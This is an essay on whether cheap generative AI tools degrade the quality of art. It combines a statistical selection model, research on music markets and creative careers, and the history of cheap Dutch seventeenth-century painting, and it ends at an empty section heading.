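# Scarcity, Abundance and the Quality of Art: What Cheap Generation Changes

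## What the scarcity argument claims

The scarcity argument is that high cost and limited access made art better, so cheap production makes it worse or worth less. Listeners have made this complaint about new music for generations. It has grown louder since 2022, when generative tools (AI systems that produce text, images, music or video from a short instruction) became widely available.

Rick Beato, a musician, record producer and YouTuber, made the argument in his June 2024 video *The Real Reason Why Music Is Getting Worse*, which had 2.6 million views within two weeks. Houghton (2024) summarised his two reasons on the music-business site Hypebot: music has become too easy to produce, so mediocre songs fill the market, and too easy to consume, so fans feel less for the music they love. Beato later told the producer Rick Rubin in an interview that Spotify was like his kitchen tap: the water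 never stops, and one glass could be Led Zeppelin's whole catalogue (MusicRadar, *I turned on the faucet in my kitchen*). He contrasted this with the days when one friend might own a Jimi Hendrix record and another a Beatles record, and they would take them to each other's houses to trade or tape.

Many people believe the reverse. In *Sora 2*, his 2025 announcement of the video generator Sora 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted a "Cambrian explosion" of creativity that could drastically raise the quality of art and entertainment. The early results were more modest. Every's *OpenAI Made Video Creation Effortless* (2025) found the app's feed full of videos of Altman stealing computer chips from a shop or barbecuing prawns.

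Mikey Shulman, who runs the music generator Suno, makes a better version of the optimistic case. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, he recalls when laptops let thirteen-year-olds make beats in their bedrooms. He says the flood of music people feared did come, bringing more bad music but also "way more great music". Shulman has a product to sell, but the blog Pixel Envy similarly replied to Beato that more good music comes out now than ever because anyone can turn an idea into a published work, and that the extra bad music does little harm.

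Beato and Shulman could both be right. Suppose 10,000 songs come out in a year and one in a hundred is good. Cheap tools then raise the total to 100,000, and the good share falls to one in two hundred. A listener who picks at random is now half as likely to pick a good song, but the number of good songs has risen from 100 to 500. Neither man offers much evidence on whether the real numbers look anything like this.

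### Four claims

The scarcity argument bundles together at least four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

High production costs filter songs before they are recorded. When a record needs a studio, session players and a label's money, somebody has to believe in the song first, and weak songs tend to be rejected. This is most of what Beato means by "too easy to produce". The filter depends on how well funders can spot good work in advance, which the selection model in the next section makes precise.

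One claim is that limits discipline the maker. The same songwriter supposedly writes a better song after years of practice, or when short studio time forces her to choose. In *AI-Generated Music Isn't Art*, a broadside by a music writer, Kennelty (2026) doesn't want a high barrier to making music, and is happy for anyone to buy ten guitar pedals and make a horrible noise. But he does want "a basic hurdle" of time invested, and he compares typing a prompt to ordering a pizza and calling oneself a chef. Shulman describes the same hurdle. Whiskey Riff (2025) reported him saying that making music takes a lot of time and practice and that most people don't enjoy most of it. Kennelty thinks those hours do something for the music or the musician, while Shulman sees them mainly as an obstacle.

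The scarcity argument holds that artists earn a living because buyers cannot get their work, or a close substitute, for free, and that this income funds their next work. Hypebot's *Mark My Words* (2026) warns that if making a song no longer requires an artist, the artist economy is over. The Illusion of More's *Opportunity Costs (and with AI it may cost a bunch)*, an essay from around the time of the 2023 Hollywood writers' deal, raises a more specific worry about composers of stock music. They write serviceable tracks in familiar styles for commercial use, and could lose that work to a generator that is merely adequate.

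The scarcity argument also claims that rarity gives art value. The same essay makes this claim when it says "If everyone is an artist then nobody is", and gives the example of children's drawings on a million refrigerators, which have no market. Beato's tap comparison belongs here as well, since the Led Zeppelin that comes out of the tap is the same music as before.

People accept some of these claims and reject others. Pixel Envy rejects the filter and has little patience with the idea that streaming devalues artistry, but ends by wishing that musicians were paid properly. These views are consistent with each other, so a finding about musicians' incomes, for example, cannot settle an argument about whether record labels had good taste.

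### Three costs that fell at different times

Arguments from history often slide between three different costs.

The cost of copying art fell before the cost of making it. Print made books cheap to copy, and the phonograph did the same for performances. An Astral Codex Ten essay on wonder and technology gives the example of the tenor Enrico Caruso. Hearing him had once meant a long journey to Italy, but by 1910 people could hear him at home twenty times a day. Caruso still had to learn to sing and then perform. Cheap copying didn't reduce the work of making the original, but it gave whoever did that work a far bigger audience.

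Then digital recording and cameras made equipment cheaper, while online shops made distribution cheaper and let musicians and novelists sell their work without a company's approval. Many more people could try, but each still had to write the song or book, and their time limited how many they could finish.

What has fallen now is production cost: the money, time and skill needed to make the first finished version of a work. Film gives the most striking figures. 李 (2026), in *首部AI电影进院线*, a report for the Chinese business magazine *Caijing*, covers a science-fiction feature about the Sanxingdui bronzes in which AI generated every image. Its producer, Bona Film Group, put the cost in the region of ten million yuan, against at least 300 million by conventional methods. That is a studio's own estimate of a film it never shot, so the ratio deserves some caution. Further down the market, a company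 in Wuhan cut the cost of a two-hour AI drama from between 300,000 and 500,000 yuan to about 5,000, and at its peak turned out more than a hundred in a day. (That figure comes from the founder of the firm that supplied the software.)

The number of works, then, no longer depends on how many people are willing to spend months making them. Generators also do work that earlier tools left to people. A printing press reproduces a writer's sentences and a cheap microphone records a singer's voice, but a generator supplies the sentences and the voice. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, a philosophical paper on authorship, separates the creativity of a work from the creative agency of the person behind it, meaning how far that person's own judgement and reasons shaped the result. The two used to go together, but with generative tools a person can produce far more work, and more polished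 work, without exercising any more judgement than before. Saving Country Music's *No, AI Is Not "Just Like AutoTune"* makes a related point about livelihoods: software that tunes a vocal still needs a vocalist, while a song generator can make the musician unnecessary.

The break is less clean than this suggests. The camera was a cheap tool for photographers, but for portrait painters it was already a machine that made the picture. The Sanxingdui film also took far more than a one-line prompt. Nearly a hundred people worked on it over more than two years, produced over 1.2 million base images, and repeatedly redid finished scenes because a better model had come out.

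### What the tools can do in late 2026

A single request can now produce a finished piece of text, image, music or video, though the quality is uneven. General-purpose models write lyrics and scripts, and can turn a script into a finished video. 深眸财经's *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the video industry, describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra researched and wrote a YouTube video from one open-ended instruction, narrated it in a cloned voice and edited it ready to post. The video company Higgsfield says GPT-Image-2.5 reliably renders readable lettering and infographics, according to IT之家's *AI长视频时代来临* (2026). Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026) describes making songs from text, audio, pictures or video, and using plain language to change one lyric or give the chorus to a gospel choir without altering the rest. A smaller version of v6 is open to everyone. The Chinese model MAGI-2 generates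 30 seconds of high-definition video in one pass for 15 yuan, roughly two dollars, as 智东西's *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026) reported on 25 November. Google's rival model makes 15-second clips, and Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) announced a 30% price cut. Higgsfield raised its own limit on video length from one minute to ten in October, according to the same IT之家 article. Listed prices somewhat understate what users spend, because failed attempts cost money too. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a November comparison of four video models, relays users' complaints that a character's face changes between shots and that Chinese shop signs come out as gibberish, and its testers spent a hundred yuan on just a few clips.

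### Measuring quality

Any test of the scarcity argument needs a measure of realised quality, which can mean either popularity or artistic merit. Popularity is how many people choose a work. Artistic merit is how good the work is as art, as judged by people who have given it close attention. Six measures come up repeatedly, and each has a flaw.

| Measure | What it tracks | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
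| Critics' lists | Merit, as a small group of professionals sees it | Works that no critic got to. An annual top 50 also has 50 places in a bad year, so only lists that span many years can compare one year with another |
| Sales | Popularity among people who pay | What buyers thought afterwards, and everyone who got the work free. Price and advertising move sales too |
| Number of ratings | Popularity, as the number of people who met the work and bothered to respond | Whether they liked it. Older works have also had longer to collect ratings |
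| Star ratings | Liking, among people who chose the work | Everyone who stayed away. A novel with twelve ratings from the author's friends can outscore *Middlemarch* |
| Expert scoring | Merit, on stated criteria, ideally with the maker's name hidden | Whatever the criteria leave out. Experts can also score only so many works, and long ones are slow to judge |
| Survival | Whether people still read, play or show the work decades later | Good works that vanished by bad luck, and anything recent. It also cannot separate merit from early fame |

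The Sanxingdui film shows how little we can learn about merit from sales figures. It opened on 23 October 2026 and had taken 1.678 million yuan by 2 November. On two of those days, screenings averaged 0.3 people. The film was plainly unpopular, but so few people saw it that we can't infer from its box office what a full house would have thought. Some who did go complained about the lip movements and the continuity between scenes, which is at least evidence about the film itself. Similarly, AI-generated songs reached the music charts for the first time in 2025, according to Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts*, but this is evidence of their popularity rather than their merit.

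Even measures of liking give different results. Shulman says that when Suno's testers prefer a new model to an old one by 10 or 15 percent, the margin doesn't reliably predict how much users will like the new model. He says music has no right answers and no benchmarks.

Survival is the most misleading measure for comparing periods, though it is the one that most tempts people who think art used to be better. Pixel Envy gives the main reason, which is that nobody remembers the bad records of the past because nobody plays them any more. Comparing the surviving songs of 1970 with everything released last Friday is survivorship bias, the error of judging a period by the works that people kept. The judge's age can also bias the comparison. The NESS (2024), a science blog, describes "neural nostalgia", the idea that whatever people hear between about 12 and 22 becomes their standard for everything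 later. It adds, fairly, that this bias makes a real change harder to detect but doesn't prove that music has stayed as good.

### Better, or valued more?

"Worse" in the scarcity argument can mean that the best works are less good, or that people care less about them. Beato argues both, claiming that easy production lowers the quality of songs and that easy listening makes a song mean less to the listener, however good it is. Caruso sang just as well after the phonograph brought him into people's homes, but hearing him was no longer the event of a lifetime. The writer Erik Hoel similarly fears that AI imitations of Studio Ghibli's films will lead to a "semantic apocalypse" in which the originals feel less meaningful, even though the films themselves haven't changed.

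The two questions need different evidence. When experts score works without knowing who made them, they are judging quality, with the influence of rarity and reputation removed as far as possible. The price of an original painting is mostly evidence on the other question, and a high price may reflect the painter's name more than the painting itself.

It also matters which works people mean when they talk about quality. In *Who Is AI Music For?*, Powell (2026) describes trying Google's music generator in March and finding its songs good enough to pass unnoticed in a coffee shop. When asked for ska punk, he wrote, the model delivers a generic version that nobody would play on repeat. On this account, even the model's weaker songs are competent, but its best are not exceptional. Shulman, by contrast, reports that in the genres Suno handles less well, it produces a lot of bad music but also amazing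 results for anyone who keeps trying. An average would hide this difference, and the scarcity argument is most serious when it concerns exceptional work.

Beato has since tried the tools. In *Rick Beato just did a 180° on AI music*, Wieduwilt reports that Beato called Suno's output "shockingly good" and predicted that people would like it. Wieduwilt treats this as a reversal, and it probably is one on the question of whether easily made songs must sound mediocre. But Beato's complaint about the tap still holds, because a listener can find every song good and not care much about any of them.

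## How production cost filters what gets made

A label that turns down weak songs also turns down some great ones by mistake, so high recording costs may not have given listeners more great songs even if, as Beato believes, they kept weak ones from being recorded. A simple model can show how much these mistakes matter.

### A model of the filter

Suppose a backer is considering an idea. She might be a label executive, a film producer or an artist spending her own savings. She can't observe how good the finished work will be, so she has to guess. Her guess is the forecast quality, *s*. The work then turns out better or worse than she expected by some surprise, *e*, which is zero on average. Realised quality is

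*v* = *s* + *e*

She pays for the work only if *s* is above an entry bar, *c*, the minimum expected reward that justifies the production cost. When production gets cheaper, *c* falls. The bar applies to the forecast rather than the finished work because she has to spend the money before she can find out *v*.

Now take 100,000 ideas. Let *s* and *e* be independent, each following a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). Forecasts then account for half of the variation in quality. Call a work exceptional if *v* is above 3. If someone made all 100,000 works, about 1,695 would be exceptional. Backers make far fewer than that, and a fall in cost that lowers the bar from 2 to 1 has these effects:

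| | Bar at 2 | Bar at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works made | 2,275 | 15,866 |
| Average quality | 2.37 | 1.53 |
| Exceptional works | about 620 | about 1,430 |
| Exceptional share of works made | 27% | 9% |

Average quality drops by more than a third, and a randomly chosen work is a third as likely to be exceptional. But the number of exceptional works more than doubles.

An idea with a forecast of 2 needs a surprise above 1 to be exceptional, which has a 16% chance. An idea with a forecast of 1 needs a surprise above 2, which has only a 2.3% chance, but there are about four and a half times as many ideas around 1 as around 2. Lowering the bar from 2 to 1 lets in 13,591 extra works. Only 6% of them are exceptional, but that is still about 810 works, more than the number of exceptional works that cleared the higher bar.

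If forecasts were perfect, so that *v* = *s*, the same change would add no exceptional work at all. About 135 ideas have a forecast above 3, backers would make all of them at either bar, and everything the lower bar let in would fall between 1 and 2. (The figure is 135 rather than 1,695 because quality varies less once there are no surprises. If quality varied as much as before and the backer could foresee all of it, she would make all 1,695 at either bar.)

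At the other extreme, a backer with worthless forecasts would in effect be choosing at random. She would get about 39 exceptional works from 2,275 attempts and about 270 from 15,866, so the number of exceptional works would grow in proportion to the total. The backer in the table has a hit rate about sixteen times as high. High costs do filter out weak work in this model, but whether they also prevent good work from being made depends on the size of *e*.

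### "Nobody knows anything"

The screenwriter William Goldman wrote in 1984 that "nobody knows anything" about which films will succeed. The Harvard economist Richard Caves extended this into a principle about creative industries in general. Caves (2006) writes in *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries* that what buyers will pay for a creative work stays very uncertain until its makers have spent all the money and shown buyers the finished work. Harvard Magazine's *Film Flopology* gives the example of *Beloved*, a 1998 film of Toni Morrison's prizewinning novel, which Oprah Winfrey produced and starred in. Expectations were high, and Disney spent an estimated $80 million on making and promoting the film, but after three weeks it had taken only $21.2 million.

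Caves points out that firms spend heavily on forecasts, and that this makes sense even when the errors are large, because a slightly better chance of telling a good project from a bad one is worth a lot when so much money is at stake.

Goldman's impression is also what we should expect from someone who sees only the films that studios chose to make. In the worked example, forecasts account for half of the variation in quality across all 100,000 ideas, but only about 10% among the 2,275 that clear the bar at 2. Those works all had high forecasts, so the differences in quality among them are mostly luck. A producer looking at that record could conclude that nobody knows anything, even though the filter multiplies the hit rate by sixteen. So the rough industry figure that only about one new film in ten succeeds commercially is weaker evidence about forecasting than it seems.

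We would learn more from knowing how the rejected projects would have done. Recorded music provides partial evidence, because the major labels generally sign the most promising artists and independent labels release many of the rest. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) report in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* that independent labels and new artists account for a growing and now substantial share of the best-selling new music. If the major labels could forecast well, nearly all the best-sellers would be theirs.

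A high total cost may also filter less strictly than it appears to. Film studios pay in stages and can cancel at each one, but they often carry on, and Harvard Magazine describes Caves's account of why. Suppose a film has spent $60 million, needs another $20 million, and now looks likely to earn $30 million. Finishing it makes sense, although no one would have started it on that forecast. In the model's terms, the bar gets lower as the film nears completion.

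Generative tools change the order of events more drastically. When a full version of a song costs a few cents to make, its maker has little need to forecast how it will turn out. She can listen to the finished song before deciding whether to release it. She is then choosing on something close to *v* instead of *s*, so she should judge better than any label executive with a demo tape, provided she doesn't just upload everything.

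### What a tripling of new music was worth

Aguiar and Waldfogel tried to estimate the value of works that are released only because production costs have fallen. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of new music products released each year in the United States tripled, even though revenue from recorded music was collapsing. They compared the benefit of these additional releases with that of the "long tail" in online retail, where unlimited shelf space lets a shop stock obscure records that a high-street shop would leave out. This helps buyers only a little, because few people want those records. If labels could forecast a record's appeal perfectly, cheaper production would have the same modest effect, because the additional releases would all be less appealing than the ones labels would have released anyway.

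Their data covered annual sales of digital singles in the United States, Canada and 15 European countries from 2006 to 2011, or nearly four million tracks by about 75,000 artists. They first needed a measure of how appealing each song was, and got it from a nested logit model of demand, a standard tool for inferring what people like from what they choose. Each month, every consumer either buys one song or buys none. A song's appeal, δ, follows from its share of the market:

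δ = ln *S* − ln *S*₀ − σ ln(*S* / (1 − *S*₀))

Here *S* is the song's market share, *S*₀ is the share of choices in which the consumer bought nothing, and σ measures how readily consumers substitute one song for another. When σ is 0, a new song adds many new sales, but as σ approaches 1, it mostly takes sales from other songs. The preferred estimate of σ was 0.751, so songs are fairly close substitutes.

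Next they forecast δ for new American songs from things an investor could know beforehand, such as genre, the artist's past sales and the label. They estimated the equation on 2010 releases and applied it to 2011 releases, so that the forecast would not rely on hindsight. The forecast explained 32% of the variation in appeal.

Finally, they removed two-thirds of the 2011 releases to imitate a world in which production had stayed expensive. Removing the songs with the worst forecasts cost American buyers $10.09 million of consumer surplus (the value buyers get from works beyond what they pay). Removing the songs that actually turned out worst, which corresponds to the usual long tail, cost them only $0.51 million. The works that cheap production let in were therefore worth nearly twenty times as much as they would have been if labels could perfectly predict how songs would turn out.

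The multiple hardly changes with σ, but it is very sensitive to the quality of the forecasts. It fell to 13 with a version of the equation that explained 41% of the variation, and to 7.6 with one that explained 43%. It was more than fifteen in Aguiar and Waldfogel's 2015 draft and is nearly twenty in the published article. The abstract's wording, however, went from "perhaps by more than an order of magnitude" in the 2016 draft to "substantially more" in the published version, which leaves the figure to the body of the article. The cautious wording is justified because the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

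The 32% could be too high or too low. Label executives hear the songs, while the forecasting equation doesn't account for how they sound, so real backers can probably make better forecasts than the equation does. But labels spend more on promoting the artists they believe in, which helps make their forecasts come true. Sales measure popularity, so none of this shows how well anyone can forecast artistic merit.

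The worked example assumes that backers predict quality better than this estimate suggests. If forecasts explained only a third of the variation in quality, and backers made the same numbers of works as in the example, cheaper production would raise the number of exceptional works from about 410 to about 1,160. Both figures are lower than those in the table because the backers choose less well, but the proportional gain is larger.

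In absolute terms the gain was tiny. Americans spent about $7 billion on recorded music in 2011, and the extra songs released that year were worth $10 million to them. Including the extra releases from earlier years since 2000 brings the total to about $43 million. Without the extra 2011 songs, listeners would still have had more than two million others, and most people can find something else they like. Aguiar and Waldfogel also estimate that for the number of releases to triple, the cost a song had to recoup must have fallen about a hundredfold, from roughly $1,800 to $19.

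### When extra works add nothing at the top

The optimistic result assumes that the extra works deviate from their expected quality as much as other works do. If cheap production instead adds 50,000 works whose quality averages −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a work above 2 would have to be six standard deviations better than their average. The expected number of such works among the 50,000 is about 0.00005, and adding ten times as many works would raise it only to about 0.0005.

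The narrow spread reduces the number of excellent works more than the low average does. If the 50,000 works still averaged −1 but varied as much as the original ideas (a standard deviation of about 1.41), around 117 would be above 3. This is why the disagreement between Powell and Shulman over song generators matters. Powell's generic ska punk suggests a narrow spread, while Shulman's mix of bad songs and amazing ones suggests a wide one, in which case a large number of generated songs would include some excellent ones.

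*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, makes the extreme assumption that generated work is cheap whatever the user's skill but can't exceed a fixed quality ceiling. The quality of human work rises with skill, and so does the cost of achieving it. The model predicts that people whose own work would be slightly better than the ceiling will switch to the generator, because the small gain in quality doesn't justify the extra cost. Human work just above the ceiling therefore disappears, while the most skilled people carry on as before. A better generator would raise the ceiling, however.

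People who argue about whether quality has fallen are often comparing different things. They may compare works at the same percentile, such as the median song of 1970 and the median song of today, or at the same rank, such as the hundredth-best song of each year. In the worked example, lowering the bar from 2 to 1 reduces quality at every percentile but raises it at every rank. The median work falls from 2.36 to 1.51, and the quality needed to be in the top 1% falls from 4.87 to 4.15. But the hundredth-best work improves from 4.19 to 4.36, and the thousandth-best from about 2.5 to 3.2.

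Percentiles are the right comparison for someone who picks at random or has to read everything that comes in, like an editor with a pile of submissions. Ranks suit a listener who has time for a hundred albums a year and some way of finding the best ones. Both comparisons can mislead. Adding the 50,000 weak works to the original 2,275 lowers the quality needed for the top 1% from 4.87 to about 3.1, although every good work is still there. Ranks have the opposite bias, because adding works can never lower the quality at a given rank as long as the old works still get made. Ranks are therefore useful for measuring how much quality rises, and those 50,000 works don't raise it at all at the top ranks.

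### Do more attempts bring more successes?

Psychologists have studied this in individual careers. The equal-odds rule, which Dean Keith Simonton developed after a 1977 study of ten great composers, holds that each work a person makes has about the same chance of being a hit. People who make more therefore have more hits and more failures. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write the rule as

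*H* = ρ*T* + *u*

where *T* is the number of works a person makes, *H* is the number of hits, ρ is the average hit ratio and *u* allows for differences between people. The rule also requires that prolific people have neither better nor worse hit ratios than others. Simonton (1991), in *Emergence and realization of genius*, tested the underlying theory on 120 classical composers, counting popular works as hits, and concluded that it explained how eminence, lifetime output and the timing of hits were related.

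The rule implies that composers never get better at telling their good ideas from their bad ones. Kozbelt (2004), in *Creativity Over the Lifespan in Classical Composers*, thought this hard to reconcile with the careers of Beethoven, Haydn and Verdi, since critics admire nearly all their major late works. He examined 6,560 works by 18 composers, using published ratings and numbers of recordings to identify the masterpieces. The hit ratio, or share of works that were masterpieces, rose with age for most of the composers and fell for none. Output peaked at about age 40, but the hit ratio peaked at about 53. Pacific Standard's *You Can’t Hurry Greatness* describes a similar result for 2,575 songs by five songwriters, all of whom peaked late.

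Kozbelt's findings count against a constant hit ratio, but they don't show that writing more means writing worse. In his main analysis, how much a composer wrote in a given period had no significant effect on the composer's hit ratio after controlling for age. Minor and major works also tended to come in the same periods, though the correlation was weaker than in earlier studies. *And, not or*, a study of members of the US National Academy of Sciences, found roughly what the selection model predicts. In a scientist's more productive years, the most-cited paper was cited more, the least-cited paper was cited less, and the average stayed the same.

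Hit ratios do differ between people, however. In Kozbelt's data, Handel's was 0.18 and Wagner's was 0.70. *Strict Equal Odds* (Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test for such differences, based on how much scatter there would be around the line if everyone had the same hit ratio and only luck varied. More scatter than that indicates real differences between people, and significantly less is evidence against the equal-odds rule itself. Forthmann and Dumas fitted several models to the records of 50 eminent neurosurgeons, and the one that gave everyone the same hit ratio did far worse than the one that let it vary.

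Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, measured these differences using data on millions of people in film, music, books and science. They modeled the impact of each work as a stable personal factor multiplied by luck. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of the same form as *v* = *s* + *e*. Luck accounted for slightly more than half of the variation (e.g. 51% in classical music and hip-hop, and 55% among book authors), so the even split in the worked example is plausible. But a backer who knew only a person's past work would forecast less accurately than this split implies, because the researchers estimated the personal factor from whole careers, including later works. The factor may not measure talent, either. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) cites a critique arguing that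 it reflects promotion more than the quality of the work.

The equal-odds rule can't be carried over from one person to a whole market, because it concerns what happens when one composer, such as Haydn, writes more. Cheap production also brings in other people, including many whom backers had turned down for good reasons, and studies of eminent composers and neurosurgeons have no data on them. It is also unclear what counts as an attempt when someone generates a hundred versions of a song in an afternoon. The composers' works, by contrast, were pieces that somebody had thought worth finishing.

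A market can produce more exceptional works even when the hit rate falls, as long as the number of works grows by a larger factor. In the worked example, the number of works grows sevenfold while the hit rate falls to a third, so exceptional works more than double. With the 50,000 weak works, the hit rate falls exactly as fast as the number of works grows, so the number of exceptional works stays the same. The early figures for books lie somewhere between these two cases. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that monthly releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that average use fell while the number of modestly used books rose.

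## Painting when pictures became cheap: Dutch market art and photography

Painters in the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic produced millions of pictures and sold many for a few days' wages. Rembrandt, Vermeer and Frans Hals all worked in that market, so if cheap production makes the best work worse, the damage should be visible there.

### Output, prices and owners

Historians commonly estimate that Dutch painters produced five to ten million paintings over the two centuries of the Republic, although at least one recalculation was much lower. These totals are uncertain because they come from multiplying one estimate by another. John Michael Montias, an economist who spent years in the Delft archives, estimated that about 700 painters were making roughly 65,000 pictures a year around 1650, or nearly two a week each. Some painters did work at that pace, but others took months over a single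 picture, so the average is hard to estimate, and a modest change in it moves the total by millions.

People who were not rich also bought paintings. Sluijter (2009), in *On Brabant Rubbish, Economic Competition, Artistic Rivalry*, quotes an English traveller, Peter Mundy, who in 1640 noticed paintings in the workshops of butchers, smiths and cobblers. Montias thought that perhaps two-thirds of Delft households owned at least one. In sixty household inventories from The Hague (lists of possessions that notaries drew up, often after a death), well-to-do middle-class families owned an average of 32 pictures and wealthy magistrates an average of 41.

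A skilled craftsman earned a little over a guilder a day. At some Amsterdam auctions between 1607 and 1613, most pictures sold for between half a guilder and ten guilders, but a Rembrandt or a Rubens could cost 500 guilders or more.

### A faster way to paint

Montias (1990), in *The influence of economic factors on style*, explains the low prices with a distinction from industrial economics between process innovations, which make an existing product cheaper, as the mechanical loom did for cloth, and product innovations, which create a new product, such as the car. The two are often separate in a factory, because a new loom needn't change the cloth, but almost every shortcut in painting visibly changes the work. Sixteenth-century Flemish workshops saved labour with ready-made patterns and interchangeable carved figures, and buyers paid less for the results.

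Montias argues that in the first half of the seventeenth century, for the first time, a quicker way of painting was also a style that people wanted. Landscape painters replaced fine detail with broad brushwork in a narrow range of colours, an approach art historians call tonal painting. Their pictures typically sold for 15 to 30 guilders, while older, more detailed landscapes cost 70 to 100.

Jan van Goyen (1596–1656) took this method to an extreme. According to Sluijter's *Jan van Goyen* (2021), he painted a few colours over a thin ground in a single layer of loose strokes, which saved time and materials. The traditional method needed an underpainting and several further layers. In 1678 the painter and writer Samuel van Hoogstraten told a story about three artists competing to paint the best picture in a day. Van Goyen covers his panel with patches of light and dark, then picks out a distant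 view and some peasants' cottages with a few touches of the brush. He loses to the marine painter Jan Porcellis. The story is probably invented, but the pace is believable. Porcellis did sign a contract in 1615 to deliver two pictures a week for twenty weeks.

According to the notes to *Jan van Goyen*, the average valuation of a Van Goyen before 1660 was 19.2 guilders, against 67 for a work by Cornelis van Poelenburch, who painted Italian scenes in fine detail. Montias compared two groups of landscape painters and found that the detailed pictures cost about four times as much as the quickly painted ones. Sluijter adds that the detailed pictures took at least four times as long to paint. If both figures are right, buyers paid at least as much for an hour of Van Goyen's time as for an hour of a detailed painter's time, which people don't usually do for an inferior substitute. Sluijter warns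 that the samples are small.

Good judges also admired the quickly painted pictures. Constantijn Huygens, a poet, courtier and connoisseur, praised Van Goyen and Poelenburch in the same sentence around 1630. He also thought Porcellis had far surpassed Hendrik Vroom, whose detailed paintings of ships cost much more. In 1641 Jan Orlers, a burgomaster of Leiden, gave Van Goyen more space in his book on the city than he gave Rembrandt. Van Goyen is the painter named most often in a large sample of Leiden inventories. He was less successful at court, where the ruling Orange family owned at least nineteen Poelenburchs and no Van Goyens.

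Van Goyen's work was uneven. He speculated in property, and when his debts grew he painted more. The standard catalogue lists 16 dated pictures from 1639 and 67 from 1646, and Sluijter, who admires him, calls many from the 1640s rather uninteresting. At a large sale in The Hague in 1647, the median price of his pictures was only 12.5 guilders, but eleven fetched between 22 and 32, prices rare at that auction.

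The art historian Reindert Falkenburg uses that median to argue that Sluijter overstates Van Goyen's prices. He also doubts that a seventeenth-century painter would have planned new types of landscape as a market strategy. Sluijter concedes that Van Goyen wouldn't have thought in those terms, but replies that painters knew they had to keep buyers interested. This dispute about motives makes little difference to the scarcity argument, because either way Van Goyen made more pictures for less money each, and connoisseurs valued them.

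Learning to paint, however, did not get easier. Van Goyen had trained under six masters before he could finish a landscape in a day or two. His career shows that a skilled person can work both quickly and well, which is a narrower conclusion than people usually want to draw from the Dutch example.

### How cheap imports raised the standard

In 1608, shortly before the Dutch Republic's truce with Spain, large numbers of cheap paintings began arriving from Antwerp. That November, Amsterdam's painters complained to the city council that foreigners were auctioning poor copies to people who knew little about painting. They warned that the whole country would soon fill with "rubbish and inferior apprentices' work". Leiden's painters protested in 1609 and 1610. Both cities restricted sales by outsiders, with little effect. Sellers could evade Amsterdam's rules by giving pictures to a resident as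 security for a debt, pretending they couldn't pay, and letting him auction them.

The local painters expected to lose their living, but the market grew instead. Haarlem had 17 active painters in 1605 and 90 in 1635, while its population rose only from 30,000 to about 42,000. (The text of Sluijter's article says that the number of painters per thousand inhabitants rose about eightfold, but these figures, from its notes, give a little under fourfold.)

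Sluijter's explanation starts with the many refugees from the south who had settled in the Dutch towns and were used to decorating their homes with inexpensive pictures. Their Dutch neighbours picked up the habit. Young painters, many of them immigrants' children, then had to compete with very cheap imports, and the best way was to paint the same subjects better and charge not much more. Esaias van de Velde, a pioneer of the quickly painted Dutch landscape and Van Goyen's teacher, had grown up in this trade. His mother organised an auction of very cheap paintings in 1609.

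This is a hypothesis, and Sluijter presents it as one. The complaints about rubbish come from painters who had every reason to run down their rivals, and he doubts that the imports were as bad as they claimed. The fast technique may itself have come from Antwerp, where Cornelis Molenaer could reportedly paint a large landscape in a day before Van Goyen was born. What the Haarlem figures do show is that the newcomers weren't all hacks. Art historians know works by 10 of the 17 painters active in 1605, and by 45 of the 54 active in 1625. A flood of forgettable painters would have pushed that share down. (Part of the rise may only mean that faster painters left more pictures to survive.)

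### Other explanations for the quality

The Republic was also rich, and its wealth is a serious rival to cheapness as an explanation. But wealth doesn't explain why people spent their money on paintings. Rich aristocrats bought tapestries. In Haarlem, gold- and silversmiths, who also sold luxuries, outnumbered painters two to one in the first decade of the century, but from 1615 the number of painters grew much faster than the number of smiths.

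The immigration explanation has a similar timing problem. Refugee arrivals from the south peaked in the 1580s, but between 1600 and 1605 only four of Haarlem's nineteen painters were southerners. The immigrants seem to have mattered more as customers and parents of painters than as painters.

Claartje Rasterhoff, a historian who has studied Dutch painting and publishing side by side, emphasises clustering. Painters, dealers and buyers lived close together in a few towns a short journey apart, so an artist could easily see what rivals were doing and either copy it or do something different. The economists Federico Etro and Elena Stepanova also emphasise competition. Using a price index they built from Amsterdam inventories, they argue that high prices early in the century attracted painters into the trade, and that competition among them then brought prices down. The index is good evidence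 about prices, but weaker evidence of whether the pictures got better.

Guild training maintained some standards, since an apprentice spent about six years with one or more masters. But the guilds had stopped testing painters at the end of their training. In Delft, a glassmaker had to make a set piece before he could become a master, and even a decorator had to copy a painting of an ox, but an artist didn't have to submit anything. Montias suggests that the masters could no longer agree on what a good painting was, once a picture that took a day could be as good as one that took a month. They let the market decide who could make a living. In terms of the selection model, the filter now came after the paintings were made instead of before.

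These explanations overlap, and evidence from one country isn't enough to separate them. The Dutch case does show that mass production doesn't always ruin the best work. It is much weaker evidence that low prices made the best work better, because the crowding and competition that helped lower prices may themselves have improved the painting.

Some of the greatest Dutch pictures were expensive. By the late 1640s, rich collectors wanted something more refined than a 20-guilder landscape, and a school of "fine painters" grew up to supply it. Gerard Dou is said to have spent weeks painting a broom. Vermeer probably finished two major pictures a year, and one patron in Delft, Pieter van Ruijven, bought nearly half of his mature output and lent him money. These painters worked slowly for rich buyers who paid 300 guilders or more, which fits the scarcity argument. But they worked in a country already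 full of cheap pictures, and on Montias's account the success of the cheap style created the demand for theirs. Some painters sold to both markets. Pieter de Molijn made monochrome landscapes for a wide public and more delicate, colourful ones for collectors, according to *Pieter de Molijn (1597–1661)* (2017).

### When the walls were full

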